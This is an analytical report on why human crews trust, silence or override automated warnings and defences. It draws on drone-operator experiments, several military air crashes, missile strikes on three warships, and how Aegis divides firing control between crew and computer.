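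Aviators who used the automation more scored higher, by about one point for every additional 10 percent of the time they used it, but they didn't find the work any easier. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators were still monitoring the automation. If so, an aid can improve a crew's results without making their work easier, which is what would make them want to use it.

Wilson and colleagues tested 22 Army drone operators in the Army's own simulator. During a one-hour mission, software alerted the operators to armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm whether each vehicle was really there. The alerts were 90 percent accurate for half the operators and 70 percent accurate for the other half. Scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ between the groups. (For one questionnaire, the report gives a t value of 3.0 with a p value of 0.77, which can't both be right. A t value of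 0.30 would fit.)

Operators with the more accurate software did agree more strongly with two individual statements, that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The second is close to the comparison that Lee and Moray had in mind. But the questionnaires contained many statements, and answers to one or two could easily differ by chance.

The most tired operators appeared to distinguish most sharply between the good and bad versions of the software. All of them took part in the evening, most after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people save effort by no longer supervising an aid they find unreliable. This is only a lead for further research, because the groups average fewer than four people when the 22 operators are divided by accuracy and by three levels of fatigue.

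The best-supported findings about serving aviators are that they accept help when they are busy and hand over some tasks much more readily than others. Neither Army experiment reproduced the students' refusal to use a better-performing aid, but neither asked participants to choose between their own score and the machine's.

Serving operators sometimes refuse reliable automation outside the laboratory. Wilson and colleagues mention that Army operators of the Shadow drone reject its highly reliable automatic landing feature and land the drone manually, using a complex checklist that gives them more chances to make a mistake. Wilson and colleagues don't report how often this happens or the operators' reasons, which could include distrust, pride in a manual skill or a wish to keep in practice.

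## Warnings silenced or disregarded in military aircraft

Flight recorders can preserve what a crew said and did around the time of a warning, which gives some evidence of their reasons. Investigators have reconstructed three fatal military crashes this way. Two involved Polish transports that flew into the ground, one with its terrain warnings muted and the other with them sounding. The third involved a US Osprey whose crew received six gearbox warnings in about half an hour and was still flying 18 minutes after the sixth.

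### How a terrain warning system computes an alert

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) projects the aircraft's path from its satellite navigation position, altimeter height, speed and direction, and compares that path with a stored map of the ground. If the path will pass too close to the ground, a recorded voice calls "terrain ahead", and "pull up" if the danger becomes urgent. A common version, the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS), also uses a radio altimeter to measure the distance to the ground directly below. It calls out heights during a descent and warns of a high sink rate or a steep bank.

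A pressure altimeter converts air pressure to height using a reference pressure that the crew sets. Near the ground, an error of one hectopascal in that setting shifts the reading by about eight metres. If the altimeter reads too high, a terrain warning system that uses the reading will warn too late or not at all.

Every landing is a descent into terrain, so the system allows less clearance near the runways in its database. Suppose it requires 150 metres everywhere else. An aircraft on a normal three-degree approach drops below that height 2.9 kilometres from touchdown. At 75 metres per second, a crew landing at an unlisted airfield would hear alerts for the last 38 seconds of a safe approach.

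Military crews land at unlisted airfields more often than airline crews because they use rough strips and foreign bases. They also fly low on purpose. A crew following a valley at 100 metres to stay below enemy radar may hear alerts throughout a flight that is going to plan. These nuisance alerts are technically correct but useless at that moment, and they use the same words as an alert before a crash. Crews can usually switch them off, but the alerts then stay off until someone remembers to switch them back on.

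### Mirosławiec: a muted warning

On 23 January 2008, a Polish Air Force C-295M transport crashed in mist and under very low cloud on its second attempt to land at Mirosławiec air base. *Przyczyny katastrofy w Mirosławcu* (2008), from the Polish aviation publisher Altair, reproduces the main findings of the military accident commission. The direct cause, according to the commission, was that the crew, their attention badly divided, let the aircraft bank too steeply without noticing, and it lost lift and fell.

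The muted EGPWS audio was one of 12 factors that the commission said influenced this cause. Without the audio, the crew got no spoken warning of the steep bank or the approaching ground and no height callouts on either approach. They also misread their pressure altimeters, didn't watch the radio altimeter, and looked outside for the ground while they were still in cloud. The controller guiding them down by radar also made mistakes.

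A working audio warning might have given the crew very little time to react. FlightGlobal reports that the bank passed 19 degrees and then grew by 5 or 6 degrees per second, and that a warning should have sounded at 40 degrees. It gives the final attitude as 76 degrees of pitch and 21 of bank, but those figures must have been reversed if the bank had already passed 40. With a final bank of 76 degrees, the crew would have had six or seven seconds after the warning. The height callouts would have started earlier and might have prompted somebody to look at the instruments.

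The audio was off because of an oversight. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the crew missed the EGPWS test before leaving Warsaw, although it was on the checklist, and never corrected the problem. The commander had not flown a C-295M with EGPWS before, so the evidence suggests unfamiliarity with the system rather than distrust caused by false alarms.

Muting can also mislead a crew who don't know about it, because a muted device sounds the same as a working one in safe flight. They could take the silence as reassurance, though there is no evidence that this crew did. A crew who had deliberately switched off a device they distrusted would not face this risk in the same way.

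### Smolensk: alerts at an unlisted airfield

Two years later, on 10 April 2010, a Polish Tu-154M crashed in fog while approaching Smolensk North, a Russian military airfield, killing all 96 people aboard, including Poland's president. This time the warnings sounded. *T154, vicinity Smolensk Russian Federation, 2010*, an accident summary, notes that the airfield was missing from the database of the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS).

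According to the *Final Report from the examination of the aviation accident no 192/2010/11* by Poland's Committee for Investigation of National Aviation Accidents, the system issued a "terrain ahead" warning twelve seconds after the aircraft passed the outer radio beacon. A moment later the commander reset his altimeter to the standard pressure of 1013 hectopascals. The system then calculated that the aircraft was higher than it was, and the warnings stopped.

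The annex *Landing approach profile of Tu-154M aircraft tail number 101* records a change in the altimeter setting from 745 to 760 millimetres of mercury, which added 168 metres to the indicated height. The first alert had come at about 340 metres above the airfield, and the next came at about 180. This 160-metre gap is close to the error from the new setting. The aircraft was descending at about eight metres per second, so the crew lost about 20 seconds of warning.

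The committee's history of the flight describes the commander's change to the setting and its effect but gives no motive. A Flight Safety Foundation summary quotes the Polish report as saying that the purpose was to "fool the TAWS", though it attributes the change to the copilot. If that was the purpose, this was a case of silencing an alert believed to be a nuisance. The belief was reasonable at that moment, because the aircraft was still above the correct approach path and the TAWS would have given the alert at an unlisted airfield anyway.

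The same belief would have been disastrous a few seconds later. The aircraft was 35 metres above the approach path at 3.5 kilometres from the runway and 20 metres below it at 2.5 kilometres. At 310 kilometres per hour, it covered that kilometre in roughly 12 seconds, and in that time "terrain ahead" changed from a probable nuisance into a true warning. The alerts resumed at about 3 kilometres, and the "pull up" warning followed at 105 metres.

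The crew could check the alerts against the controller's reports, but those reports were wrong. The controller told them they were on track and on the glide path when they were 60 metres too high and 130 metres to the left, and again when they were 20 metres too low and 80 metres to the left. Operators usually handle unreliable alarms better when they can check them, as the chemical plant experiments found, but wrong information from a check can make a true alarm look false.

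Doubt about TAWS cannot explain the whole descent, however. The crew also went below their minimum height of 100 metres without seeing the ground, and did not respond to a separate alert from the radio altimeter. The commander called for a go-around 91 metres above the ground, about 15 seconds before the crash, and two seconds later the aircraft was still descending. He had earlier told the crew to expect a go-around at 100 metres, so he may not have been responding to the warnings when he made the call.

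Lacagnina (2011), in *Causal Factors*, reports that the Russian-led inquiry named the failure to divert to another airport as the immediate cause. The inquiry also faulted the descent below the minimum height and the failure to respond to TAWS. The crew had known about the fog for almost half an hour. Before the approach, the commander said they would try once, "probably for no good", and the president's protocol director told him that the president had not yet decided what to do next. A crew who fully trusted their terrain warnings could still have attempted the approach. The altimeter change is therefore good evidence that somebody discounted the first alert, but it does little to show that distrust caused the crash.

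### The gearbox warnings on the CV-22B

A CV-22B Osprey takes off and lands like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, with a large rotor at each end of its wing. A gearbox drives each rotor. If one rotor loses drive during a landing approach, the aircraft rolls over and the crew cannot stop it.

A gear that is breaking up sheds metal into its oil. Magnetic chip detectors catch the particles, and when a particle bridges two electrodes, the system passes a current through it to burn it away. Fine debris from ordinary wear burns easily, so this reduces nuisance warnings, but larger pieces may remain. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the November 2023 crash, a successful burn produced a silent advisory in white text. If three attempts in a row failed to remove a chip, a yellow caution appeared with a tone.

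The flight manual tied these messages to three levels of urgency. After a third burn advisory in one flight, the crew had to "land as soon as practical", which meant that the pilot could choose where and when to land, but the manual did not recommend extended flight. After the caution, they had to "land as soon as possible", at the nearest safe landing area. If there were other abnormal signs as well, they had to "land immediately", ditching in the sea if necessary.

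On 29 November 2023, an Air Force CV-22B with eight people aboard left Iwakuni in Japan for an exercise. Messages about its left gearbox began 41 minutes into the flight.

| Local time | Message | Landing rule | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50:50 | First burn advisory | None | Acknowledged it |
| 13:51:13 | Second burn advisory | None | Reviewed the checklist and flew on |
| 14:03:37 | Third burn advisory | As soon as practical | Continued towards Okinawa |
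| 14:09:00 | Fourth burn advisory | As soon as practical | Continued |
| 14:18:43 | Fifth burn advisory | As soon as practical | Continued |
| 14:21:37 | Chip caution | As soon as possible | Turned towards Yakushima, about 60 miles away |
| 14:36:35 | Chip detector failure | As soon as possible | Prepared to land after one more circuit |

When the third advisory appeared, the nearest airfield was about 10 miles behind the aircraft, and Okinawa was about 300 nautical miles ahead over open water. After the caution, the crew bypassed closer options, including a runway on Satsuma-Iojima about 36 nautical miles away. At Yakushima they flew a routine landing pattern and held while a civilian aircraft took off. The gearbox failed at 14:39:49, on final approach half a mile from the runway, and all eight people aboard died.

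The investigation did not find that years of harmless chip warnings had taught Osprey crews to disregard them. When the pilot asked whether anyone aboard had ever had a chip burn, only he and the tail scanner had seen one. Chip burns were too rare in this crew's experience to have conditioned them in the way that dozens of false alerts slowed students in the gauge experiment.

The crew's response may instead have come from the manual and from gaps in what they had been told. The manual did not require a landing after the first two advisories and left the decision to the pilot after the third, so the procedures treated an advisory as a minor event. Safety assessments had rated a failure of the gearbox's internal parts as remote or improbable but recognised that it could destroy the aircraft. The office managing the Osprey programme did not always pass these findings to the services, and crew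 training on gearbox warnings did not change. According to Defense One (2024), the head of the investigation told reporters that this kind of gear had never failed before. Crews therefore had no earlier case to learn from.

The pilot voiced doubt about the device only late, when the message about a failed chip detector came up. He said he was no longer worried, since he assumed that a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings. The flight engineer reminded him that the chip caution was still showing. The pilot's remark is much better evidence of distrust than anything from Smolensk, because it was recorded at the time and he gave the faulty detector as his reason. He was wrong about the detector, since the detection system worked as designed in later tests and laboratory staff found no definite earlier defect in the detectors.

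By then the gearbox was just over three minutes from failing. The pilot's remark cannot explain why he flew on after the third advisory or chose Yakushima after the caution. The U.S. Air Force board found that those decisions, along with the gearbox failure, caused the crash. It also blamed poor risk management and crew coordination. The pilot was commanding his aircraft and the airborne part of the exercise, and several times he put the exercise first. Two crew members were busy repairing an intelligence receiver. The copilot hinted at his unease but never stated it plainly.

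After the first advisory, the Osprey's vibration sensors also recorded signals associated with a bearing in the failing part of the gearbox. The system stored these data for maintenance crews to download after landing and did not show them to the pilots. A pilot who saw both the chip warnings and the unusual vibration would have found it much harder to blame the detector.

Osprey pilots now have less discretion over when to land after a warning. ABC News, in *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear and pilot's decision*, reports that crews must land as soon as practical after the first chip burn and as soon as possible after the second, and that the programme office is working on a way to give pilots better evidence by sending them vibration data in flight. Under the new rule, the requirement to land as soon as possible would have applied to this crew 48 minutes before the gearbox failed,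 when they were near Miyazaki airport. Before the rule changed, a Japanese Osprey crew had already made a precautionary landing after a single chip burn in August 2023 (Michigan Public, 2024).

The stricter rule will probably cause more landings for harmless chips, but it makes a crew's response depend less on whether they believe the warning. This is useful when the failure is too rare for anyone to learn from experience.

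### An automatic pull-up for the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) doesn't need the pilot to respond. When the plane is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It runs in the background and the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

Auto GCAS repeatedly computes the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a terrain map. It acts only when that path is about to come within a safety margin of the terrain. A terrain warning has to come earlier, because a pilot needs time to hear it, believe it and move the controls.

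Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. The height it loses in pulling out is roughly:

Height lost = speed² × (1 − cosine of the dive angle) ÷ upward acceleration

A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, to curve the flight path upwards once gravity is subtracted, so the pull-out takes about 210 metres of height. The automatic recovery needs about 335 metres, including one second to roll upright. A warning that gives the pilot three seconds to react must sound at about 710 metres.

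On a bombing run, a pilot may intend to start pulling out at 500 metres. The warning system would interrupt every such pass, and he would soon want it off. The automatic system would stay inactive because he would always pull out before it needed to act. Waiting until the last moment to act removes most nuisance activations but leaves a smaller safety margin if the terrain map or the predicted path is wrong. The designers could accept that smaller margin only because the computer reacts much faster and more consistently than a person.

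In testing that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This is strong evidence that it pulls up when needed, but it doesn't show how often the system pulls up unnecessarily, which matters more for whether pilots leave it on.

The Air Force began fitting the automatic ground collision avoidance system to F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year. The total may be higher now, since Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians still servicing it in March 2026. The laboratory states that 75 percent of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground,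 and that the system can prevent 98 percent of those. That would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, but the 98 percent is the developer's own estimate.

Pilots seem to like Auto GCAS. A writer for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, interviewed a number of current and former F-16 pilots and had not met one who didn't like it. This is weak evidence, because the writer did not sample pilots systematically and officers may hesitate to criticise their service's equipment. The interviews also record pilots' opinions of the system rather than how they use it, so a count of how often pilots override it or switch it off would be more useful.

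The F-16's record fits the idea that crews keep a safety system on when it rarely bothers them, but it can't prove it, because Auto GCAS both activates later than a terrain warning and acts by itself. Many of its saves might have happened even if pilots had disliked it, as long as they left it on. It can also save an unconscious pilot, who couldn't respond to a warning even if he trusted it. A Fighter Sweep article about pilots who black out under high g-forces describes a student pilot whose F-16 was at 8,760 feet and 652 knots when the system began its recovery.

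The same design would be hard to adapt to the three aircraft that crashed. A large transport can't pull up as sharply as a fighter, so its recovery would have to begin earlier, when the crew might still have good reasons for flying low. Near an unlisted runway, the computer would also need a way to distinguish a landing from a crash. At Mirosławiec, automatic recovery would have helped only if it was on even when the crew missed a checklist item.

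The Osprey's gearbox showed low oil pressure only seconds before the aircraft went out of control, by which time no manoeuvre could have saved it. A useful warning has to come earlier, while the evidence is still weak, so some warnings will be false. Designers can make them more believable by adding vibration data, but someone still has to decide whether to land.

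## Warships hit with their defences silenced or on standby

A warship's crew has minutes or seconds to respond to a missile flying just above the sea, whereas the Osprey crew had half an hour. Missiles hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield in 1982, the US frigate USS Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette INS Hanit in 2006 while some of the ships' defences were impaired, silenced or on standby. Distrust of the equipment explains less of this than one might expect.

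### Receivers, decoys and self-firing guns

A ship's warning receiver picks up the radar signals that aircraft and missiles use to find their targets, and compares them with a library of known signals. The crew can then launch chaff, a cloud of thin reflective strips that may draw a missile away from the ship. If the missile keeps coming, a close-in gun may be able to shoot it down.

Stark and Hanit both carried the American Phalanx gun, which has its own radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, it fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles that come within about a mile. A missile travelling at 310 metres per second covers that mile in roughly five seconds, in which the gun can fire about 260 rounds. If an operator takes three of those seconds to decide, the gun can fire only about 110.

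Phalanx has an automatic mode and a manual mode. In manual mode, its radar should still sound an alarm, but a person must decide to fire. On standby, the gun has power but isn't ready to engage, so the crew must change its mode before it can protect them.

The Phalanx gun picks its targets by how they move, and a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can look much like a missile. Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, gave this as his reason for normally keeping the gun in manual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Friendly and neutral aircraft may pass a ship every day for months without a missile attack. Leaving the gun in automatic risks shooting one of them down each time, for protection the crew may never need. Manual mode is sensible in those conditions, as long as somebody notices when they change.

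### HMS Sheffield

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine patrol aircraft detected HMS Sheffield just after 07:50 and began tracking it, according to Ash's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy*. Two Argentine jets later fired two Exocet missiles, one of which hit the ship, killing 20 of the crew and injuring 26. According to the UK Defence Journal, the survivors abandoned Sheffield four hours later, and it sank after six days.

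Cobain (2017), reporting on the Board of Inquiry's declassified findings, writes that Sheffield's own transmissions had blanked the sensor that might have given early warning. Hampshire Prints, a print seller that publishes a short history of the ship, attributes this to Sheffield's satellite link. Anyone who forgot that the link was in use could have taken the lack of a warning to mean there was no threat, as with the muted terrain warning at Mirosławiec.

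Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, did warn the crew, but the warfare officer on duty didn't react. Nobody launched chaff or called the captain. When the missiles came into view, officers were "mesmerised" and failed to raise the alarm.

The inquiry found two of Sheffield's warfare officers negligent for failing to act on Glasgow's warning, but that doesn't establish whether they distrusted it. If they disregarded Glasgow because of earlier false reports, this would be the cry wolf phenomenon, with another ship in place of an alarm. But inexperience, or a belief that the Argentine jets were out of range, could have produced the same inaction, so the case can't be classed as distrust. The blanking of the receiver wasn't disuse either, because it was a side effect of using the radio link.

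Sheffield had no close-in gun that could fire automatically. Its best remaining defence was chaff, which somebody had to order. The board thought quick, correct reactions might have made a difference.

### USS Stark

Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocets at it. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp and released in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018), reconstructed the attack almost minute by minute. The U.S. Naval Institute considers the Navy's findings more authoritative than those of a House Armed Services Committee inquiry, because the House staff interviewed only enlisted men. On their lawyers' advice, the officers under investigation had declined to speak to the House staff.

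| Local time | The Iraqi aircraft | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Heading towards the central Gulf | The Phalanx operator left for the toilet |
| 20:58 | About 70 nautical miles away | The air-search radar picked it up |
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles away | The officer running the ship's defence told an operator to wait before radioing a warning |
| 21:05 | Turned towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody in the operations room noticed |
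| 21:07 | Fired the first missile | The officer noticed the turn and sent for the captain |
| 21:08 | Fired the second missile | The crew radioed two warnings, and a sailor went to arm the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | The crew had locked a fire-control radar onto the aircraft |

Thirty-seven sailors died. The crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

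#### The muted alarm

Stark's warning receiver could sound an alarm for an incoming missile, but the main operator had turned the alarm off. He later said that it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. False alarms would be expected to cause disuse in this way, and his account is the best evidence of distrust from any of the three ships. He gave it only after the disaster, but it is believable because it meant admitting that he had silenced a missile alarm in a war zone.

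Muting the alarm could have done harm only if the receiver recognised the missile, because otherwise the alarm would have stayed silent anyway. Neither of the receiver's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. The receiver's library contained the Exocet's signal, but the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the software may have been flawed or out of date. If the receiver did recognise the missile, the operator may have missed the symbol while answering a question from the officer in charge, and a sound could have alerted him. Specialists in electronic warfare insist that the symbol is extremely hard to miss, which makes a failure of the receiver somewhat more likely.

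Even a working alarm might have sounded too late for the crew to launch chaff. If it had sounded when the first missile was 10 kilometres away, the crew would have had about 32 seconds before impact, but the sailor who went on deck to arm the launchers needed about 45. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that armed launchers could have produced a full cloud within seconds, and that even very late use might have been effective. It blames the second missile for the casualties, so a decoy launched after the first hit might still have saved lives. However, the Navy investigation found that the first missile did more damage, even though its warhead failed to explode, because it carried burning fuel deeper into the ship.

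The crew had other signs of danger. They detected the aircraft's radar locking onto the ship at 21:02. According to a Pentagon chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1987), they judged an early radar signal to be an ordinary search. A lookout called out the incoming missile shortly before it hit, but his report never reached the officer in charge.

#### The gun on standby

Accounts differ on which mode the Phalanx gun was in. Brindel said it was in manual and that there was no time to switch it to automatic. The Navy investigation found that it was on standby throughout the attack. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, it was off until 21:08, when the crew put it on standby. Brindel was in his cabin when the missiles were launched, so he may have been describing his usual practice. The Navy's version is probably the most reliable, since Sharp's team took testimony from people who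 were in the operations room.

Brindel's fear of hitting friendly aircraft explains why the gun wasn't in automatic. In manual, it could have tracked targets without endangering anyone, so it was probably on standby because hardly anyone expected an attack. Iraqi aircraft flew past American ships every day, and Iraq was almost an ally. The officer in charge thought it unlikely that this one would fire, even though intelligence briefings had warned of indiscriminate attacks. He also believed the ship was at a lower state of readiness than Brindel thought it was.

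The gun also had a fault, but nobody appears to have left it on standby for that reason. A badly connected wire had made it fail one of its tests intermittently, and the crew had not fired it for calibration or training since 22 March. Brindel knew about the failed tests, but his combat systems officer had told him the gun would still work in "battle short", a setting that overrides protective cut-outs. This suggests that he expected it to fire if needed.

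#### Whether automatic fire would have saved Stark

The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the limit of the arc the ship's Phalanx gun could cover. A 60-degree turn to the right would have put them directly to the ship's left, but Stark held its course from first detecting the aircraft until the second missile hit. The U.S. Naval Institute thinks Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic mode and the ship had turned broadside. Automatic mode could have saved the seconds needed to authorise fire, but someone would still have had to recognise the danger in time to turn the ship.

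The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp concluded the ship's combat system could have defended it if the crew had used it properly. His conclusion covers the whole combat system, so it doesn't show that the gun alone would have been enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports that Brindel, who had by then lost his command, wrote that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Brindel had an interest in blaming the equipment, though the doubts about the receiver give his complaint some support.

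Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach without any automatic firing. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards Coontz, so these precautions were not tested, but they show how much a crew could do before deciding to shoot.

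### INS Hanit

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, Hanit was patrolling about 16 kilometres off Beirut when a C-802 anti-ship missile hit its stern and killed four sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) lists the ship's defences as 64 Barak anti-missile missiles, a Phalanx gun, chaff, other decoys and jamming devices.

Most of the INS Hanit's defences were idle when the missile hit. A Defense News article reposted in *Full details of the Hezbullah INS Hanit kill* (Herc the Merc, 2007) reports that the Barak missile system had been deactivated, and that the Phalanx gun, the decoy launchers and the electronic warfare suite were on standby. The inquiry, led by reserve officer Nir Maor, found no technical fault that mattered. A problem with the ship's radar had shortened its range, but the missile was launched close enough for the radar to have still been able to detect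 it.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Maor's committee found that an officer had deactivated Barak an hour before the attack without telling the captain. The newspaper calls him a senior naval officer, but Katz's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* describes a low-ranking electronics officer whom the navy later removed from his post.

The day after the attack, the navy said it had left automatic interception off because many Israeli aircraft were operating nearby, Greenberg reports in *Inquiry*. Navy sources added that they would have turned the system on if they had known Hezbollah had such missiles. By this account, the navy's belief about the enemy mattered more to the decision than the aircraft did. Even a tiny risk to a friendly pilot is reason enough to keep the system off if a missile attack seems impossible, but the same risk may be worth taking once an attack seems likely.

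Good evidence suggests that the belief existed beforehand. On the morning of the attack, a naval official suggested on a "gut feeling" that Hezbollah might have Iranian missiles, and senior officers on the ship called the threat "imaginary and groundless". Kessner (2006), in *Committee*, reports that planners generally assumed the danger zone extended six kilometres from the coast, just beyond the reach of Hezbollah's anti-tank missiles, and Hanit was well outside that zone. Yet Military Intelligence said it had told the navy about the anti-ship missiles in 2003.

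Hanit therefore doesn't count as a case of distrust. The concern about aircraft did involve doubt about what an automatic system might shoot at, but the mistaken belief about Hezbollah's weapons could have led to the same result on its own. Fatigue may also have contributed. One of Kessner's sources pointed out that a small crew can't stay at full battle stations for days.

It is uncertain whether automatic operation would have saved the ship. The committee thought the crew should have been able to stop the attack, and industry and defence sources told Kessner's publication that any of the ship's "four rings of defense" could have defeated the missile, though companies that sell such defences had an interest in saying so. Carlson is more doubtful in *Attack on INS Hanit!*. Working from photographs of the damage, he concludes that the missile came from directly astern, where the ship's own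 superstructure would have blocked Phalanx even in automatic mode. Barak would have had only a fleeting chance, and only in automatic mode. The missile flew at Mach 0.8 to 0.9, so its whole flight from the coast lasted less than a minute.

The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, argued that the hit could not have been prevented even with every instrument working, because two nearby ships had detected the missile and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. This is a good argument against relying on a person to authorise the shot in time, but a weaker one against automatic fire, since Barak in automatic mode would not have waited for anyone to identify the object. However, if two crews could confuse a missile with returning jets, an automatic system might have confused them too and shot down an Israeli pilot.

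## How Aegis divides control and why the Navy prefers human decisions

The crews of Stark and Hanit could set a defensive weapon to automatic or keep the firing decision for themselves. Aegis, the combat system on more than 80 US Navy warships, lets a captain set different rules for different threats. For example, a captain can let it fire by itself at anything that behaves like a sea-skimming missile but require an order for every shot at an aircraft. According to naval officers, American captains still leave automatic firing off for months at a time, and distrust of the system is only part of the reason.

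### One track from detection to firing

When the ship's radar, which can follow more than 100 targets at once, detects an aircraft, Aegis opens a track. A computer called Command and Decision then applies rules the crew has written, called doctrine statements. Kahn and colleagues describe three kinds that help with identification. An IFF statement makes the system query aircraft in a chosen area. An identification statement labels each track, as Patriot's automatic identification does. A drop-track statement removes from the display anything that looks like clutter, such as a rain cloud. The crew can activate any of these and do the rest by hand. Even a rule that cannot fire weapons can be dangerous, because a careless drop-track statement could hide a real missile.

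Aegis or the crew must next determine which tracks threaten the ship and which to deal with first. A fast missile can be more urgent than a nearer, slower one. A missile 40 kilometres away travelling at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 40 seconds, while one 15 kilometres away travelling at 300 metres per second arrives in 50.

The system then needs a weapon and a firing solution, the calculation of when and where to launch so that the interceptor meets its target. The last step is the launch. People can do most of this work, or the computer can do nearly all of it under the doctrine statements.

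### What a doctrine statement contains

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the Naval War College, lists the conditions these rules can use, including a track's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass to the ship, its identity, its IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

Real statements are not public, but in an invented example, Aegis fires automatically at an air track that nobody has labelled a friend if it is within 15 nautical miles of the ship, below 500 feet, flying faster than 450 knots, and on course to come within 2 miles of the ship. Suppose three unlabelled tracks are heading for the ship from 12 miles away.

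| Invented track | Altitude | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 50 feet | 580 knots | Aegis fires |
| Airliner | 13,000 feet | 380 knots | Aegis does nothing |
| US jet returning low with a broken transponder | 400 feet | 480 knots | Aegis fires |

The crew could save the jet by labelling it as friendly in time. They could also exempt the sector their own aircraft return through, but then a missile from that direction would get through. Tightening a doctrine statement, like raising an alarm's threshold, makes the system more likely to miss a real threat.

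Statements can also combine in ways nobody intended. One rule might label as hostile any aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF query, and another might fire on hostile tracks that come close. Neither rule alone would shoot down a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, but together they would.

Crews therefore begin drafting the statements months before a deployment. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) reports how Captain Pete Galluch, commander of the Navy's Aegis training centre, explained the routine to him during a visit. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the statements using intelligence about the region, and the ship's captain approves them. The crew tests how the statements overlap and groups some into packages. It can then activate a package for a saturation attack by pushing one button.

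### The four settings

Scharre and Kahn and colleagues give different accounts of how much Aegis does in each setting.

| Setting | Scharre | Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | People carry out the engagement | Described for identification only |
| Semi-Auto | Aegis prepares part of the firing solution, and a person decides to fire | Not listed |
| Auto SM | Aegis does more of the preparation, and a person still has to fire | Aegis picks out threatening targets and notifies people, who engage them manually |
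| Auto-Special | Aegis fires at tracks that meet the conditions unless a person stops it | The same |

The name "Auto SM" is misleading because, in both accounts, a person must act before the Standard Missile (SM), the ship's main anti-aircraft weapon, launches. In Scharre's account, that person approves an engagement that is nearly complete, but in the other, the operator is told about a target and has to engage it himself. Kahn and colleagues treat Auto SM as the equivalent of Patriot's semi-automatic mode. The table has no row for Semi-Auto, so a reader could easily mistake the two Aegis settings for one.

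Kahn and colleagues may describe the settings differently from Scharre because they used different sources. They relied on a 1991 training manual and Calfee's *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (2003), a thesis about simulating the watch team in a cruiser's operations room. Scharre relied on what Galluch told him and what he saw himself. The Navy has upgraded Aegis several times since 1983, so each account could be right about a different version. Scharre's is the better guide to the range of settings because it is more recent and comes from the people who teach them. Both accounts agree that Aegis can fire without further human action only in Auto-Special.

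Scharre also watched sailors shoot at simulated targets in each setting. A manual launch took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. Auto-Special took "a handful of heartbeats". The crews were practised and faced one target they expected, so these times are close to the best people can do.

### The fire inhibit switch

A key-operated switch can stop Aegis from launching in any setting. With the key in place and a red light showing, the weapons have no firing voltage. When an officer turns the key to the right, the light goes green and the weapons can fire. According to Scharre, the switch disables all the ship's weapons, whereas Montgomery mentions only the vertical missile launchers. Software can't override the switch because it physically breaks the circuit.

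When a crew arrives in a new region, they can test doctrine statements on real traffic by activating them with the key at red and seeing which tracks Aegis would have engaged. If a scheduled airliner meets the conditions, they can rewrite the statement. But the test covers only the traffic present at the time, and peacetime traffic may look very different from wartime traffic.

The switch also affects how much control the crew keeps in Auto-Special. In the demonstration that Scharre watched, the sailors activated Auto-Special with the switch's key at red, so nothing could fire until the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons for the captain, turned it to green. He turned it back as soon as the missile had gone. Used this way, the key gives a person the final say over each launch. If the officer leaves it at green, he has approved in advance firing at every track that meets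 the conditions, including tracks that haven't appeared yet. An investigator would need to know both the Aegis setting and the key's position to tell how much control the crew kept.

### Why captains keep the decision

Galluch told Scharre that "you're never driving around with any kind of weapons doctrine activated" unless you expect a fight. He was comfortable spending months in the Persian Gulf with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless he delegates that authority in writing to the tactical action officer. Kahn and colleagues add that several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

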